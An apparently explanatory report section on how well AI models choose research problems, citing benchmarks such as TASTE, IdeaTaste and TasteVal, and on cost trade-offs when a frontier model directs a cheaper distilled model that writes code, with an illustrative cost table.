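Choosing a research problem is the hardest part to check, and even frontier models are weak at it. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

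Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

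The pattern also appears in political economy. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, but it gives some evidence on originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not have required one.

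Distilled models have no obvious advantage in proposing research ideas. They can generate many proposals at low cost, but that helps only if something can pick out the good ones, and the best available judge is a frontier model that agrees with experts 60% of the time. A frontier model is also more likely to know the obscure result that makes a proposal promising or pointless.

### Dividing the work

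A company can let a frontier model choose the experiments and interpret them while students write and debug the code. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives for a result that both models can reach. The costs are invented but similar in scale to TasteVal's. The student's tokens cost a tenth as much as the frontier model's, but it needs 1.5 times as many tokens, and it needs four times as many experiments when it chooses them itself.

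| Arrangement | Experiments | Designing and judging | Coding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model does everything | $100 | $30 | $160 | $290 |
| Frontier model directs, student codes | $100 | $30 | $24 | $154 |
| Student does everything | $400 | $18 | $96 | $514 |

The mixed team costs about half as much as the frontier model alone, and the student alone costs the most. Using the student as the coder saves money unless its bugs raise the team's total cost by more than 88%. That margin shrinks as experiments get more expensive. If they cost $10,000 instead of $100, the student still saves only $136 on coding, and bugs that add 1.4% to the total cancel the saving. A frontier model should therefore review the student's code before a large run.

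TasteVal provides some direct evidence for such teams. With Opus 4.8 as its coder, Opus 5.5 used experiments more than twice as efficiently as the best human experts, so a strong director can do well with an older model writing the code. Dividing the roles didn't seem to reduce research quality either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed a second copy of itself and 0.80 when it worked alone.

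Dividing the work between two copies raised the cost of tokens from $101 to $190 per run, partly because other models monitored the exchange and answered questions about the coder's progress. A company could drop some of that monitoring, but it would still pay for the director to explain each experiment and read each report. Opus 4.8 is also far from a small student model. A weaker coder might need more detailed instructions, which would use more of the expensive model's tokens.

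Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI companies already use agents for a large amount of their own research and development. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Some coding therefore also needs the best model, particularly when a change affects a whole system and no existing test covers it.

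The evidence favours using distilled models for most of the volume of research work and frontier models for most of the decisions. Distilled models are well suited to writing code that has good tests, running small experiments, reading logs and proposing variations on a known method. Frontier models should choose the problems and experiments, design the tests, interpret surprising results and take over when a distilled model fails. Distilled models will be able to do more of the work as they improve and as more tasks gain reliable tests. With a reliable test, a distilled model can make many cheap attempts at a task that would otherwise need one good attempt.
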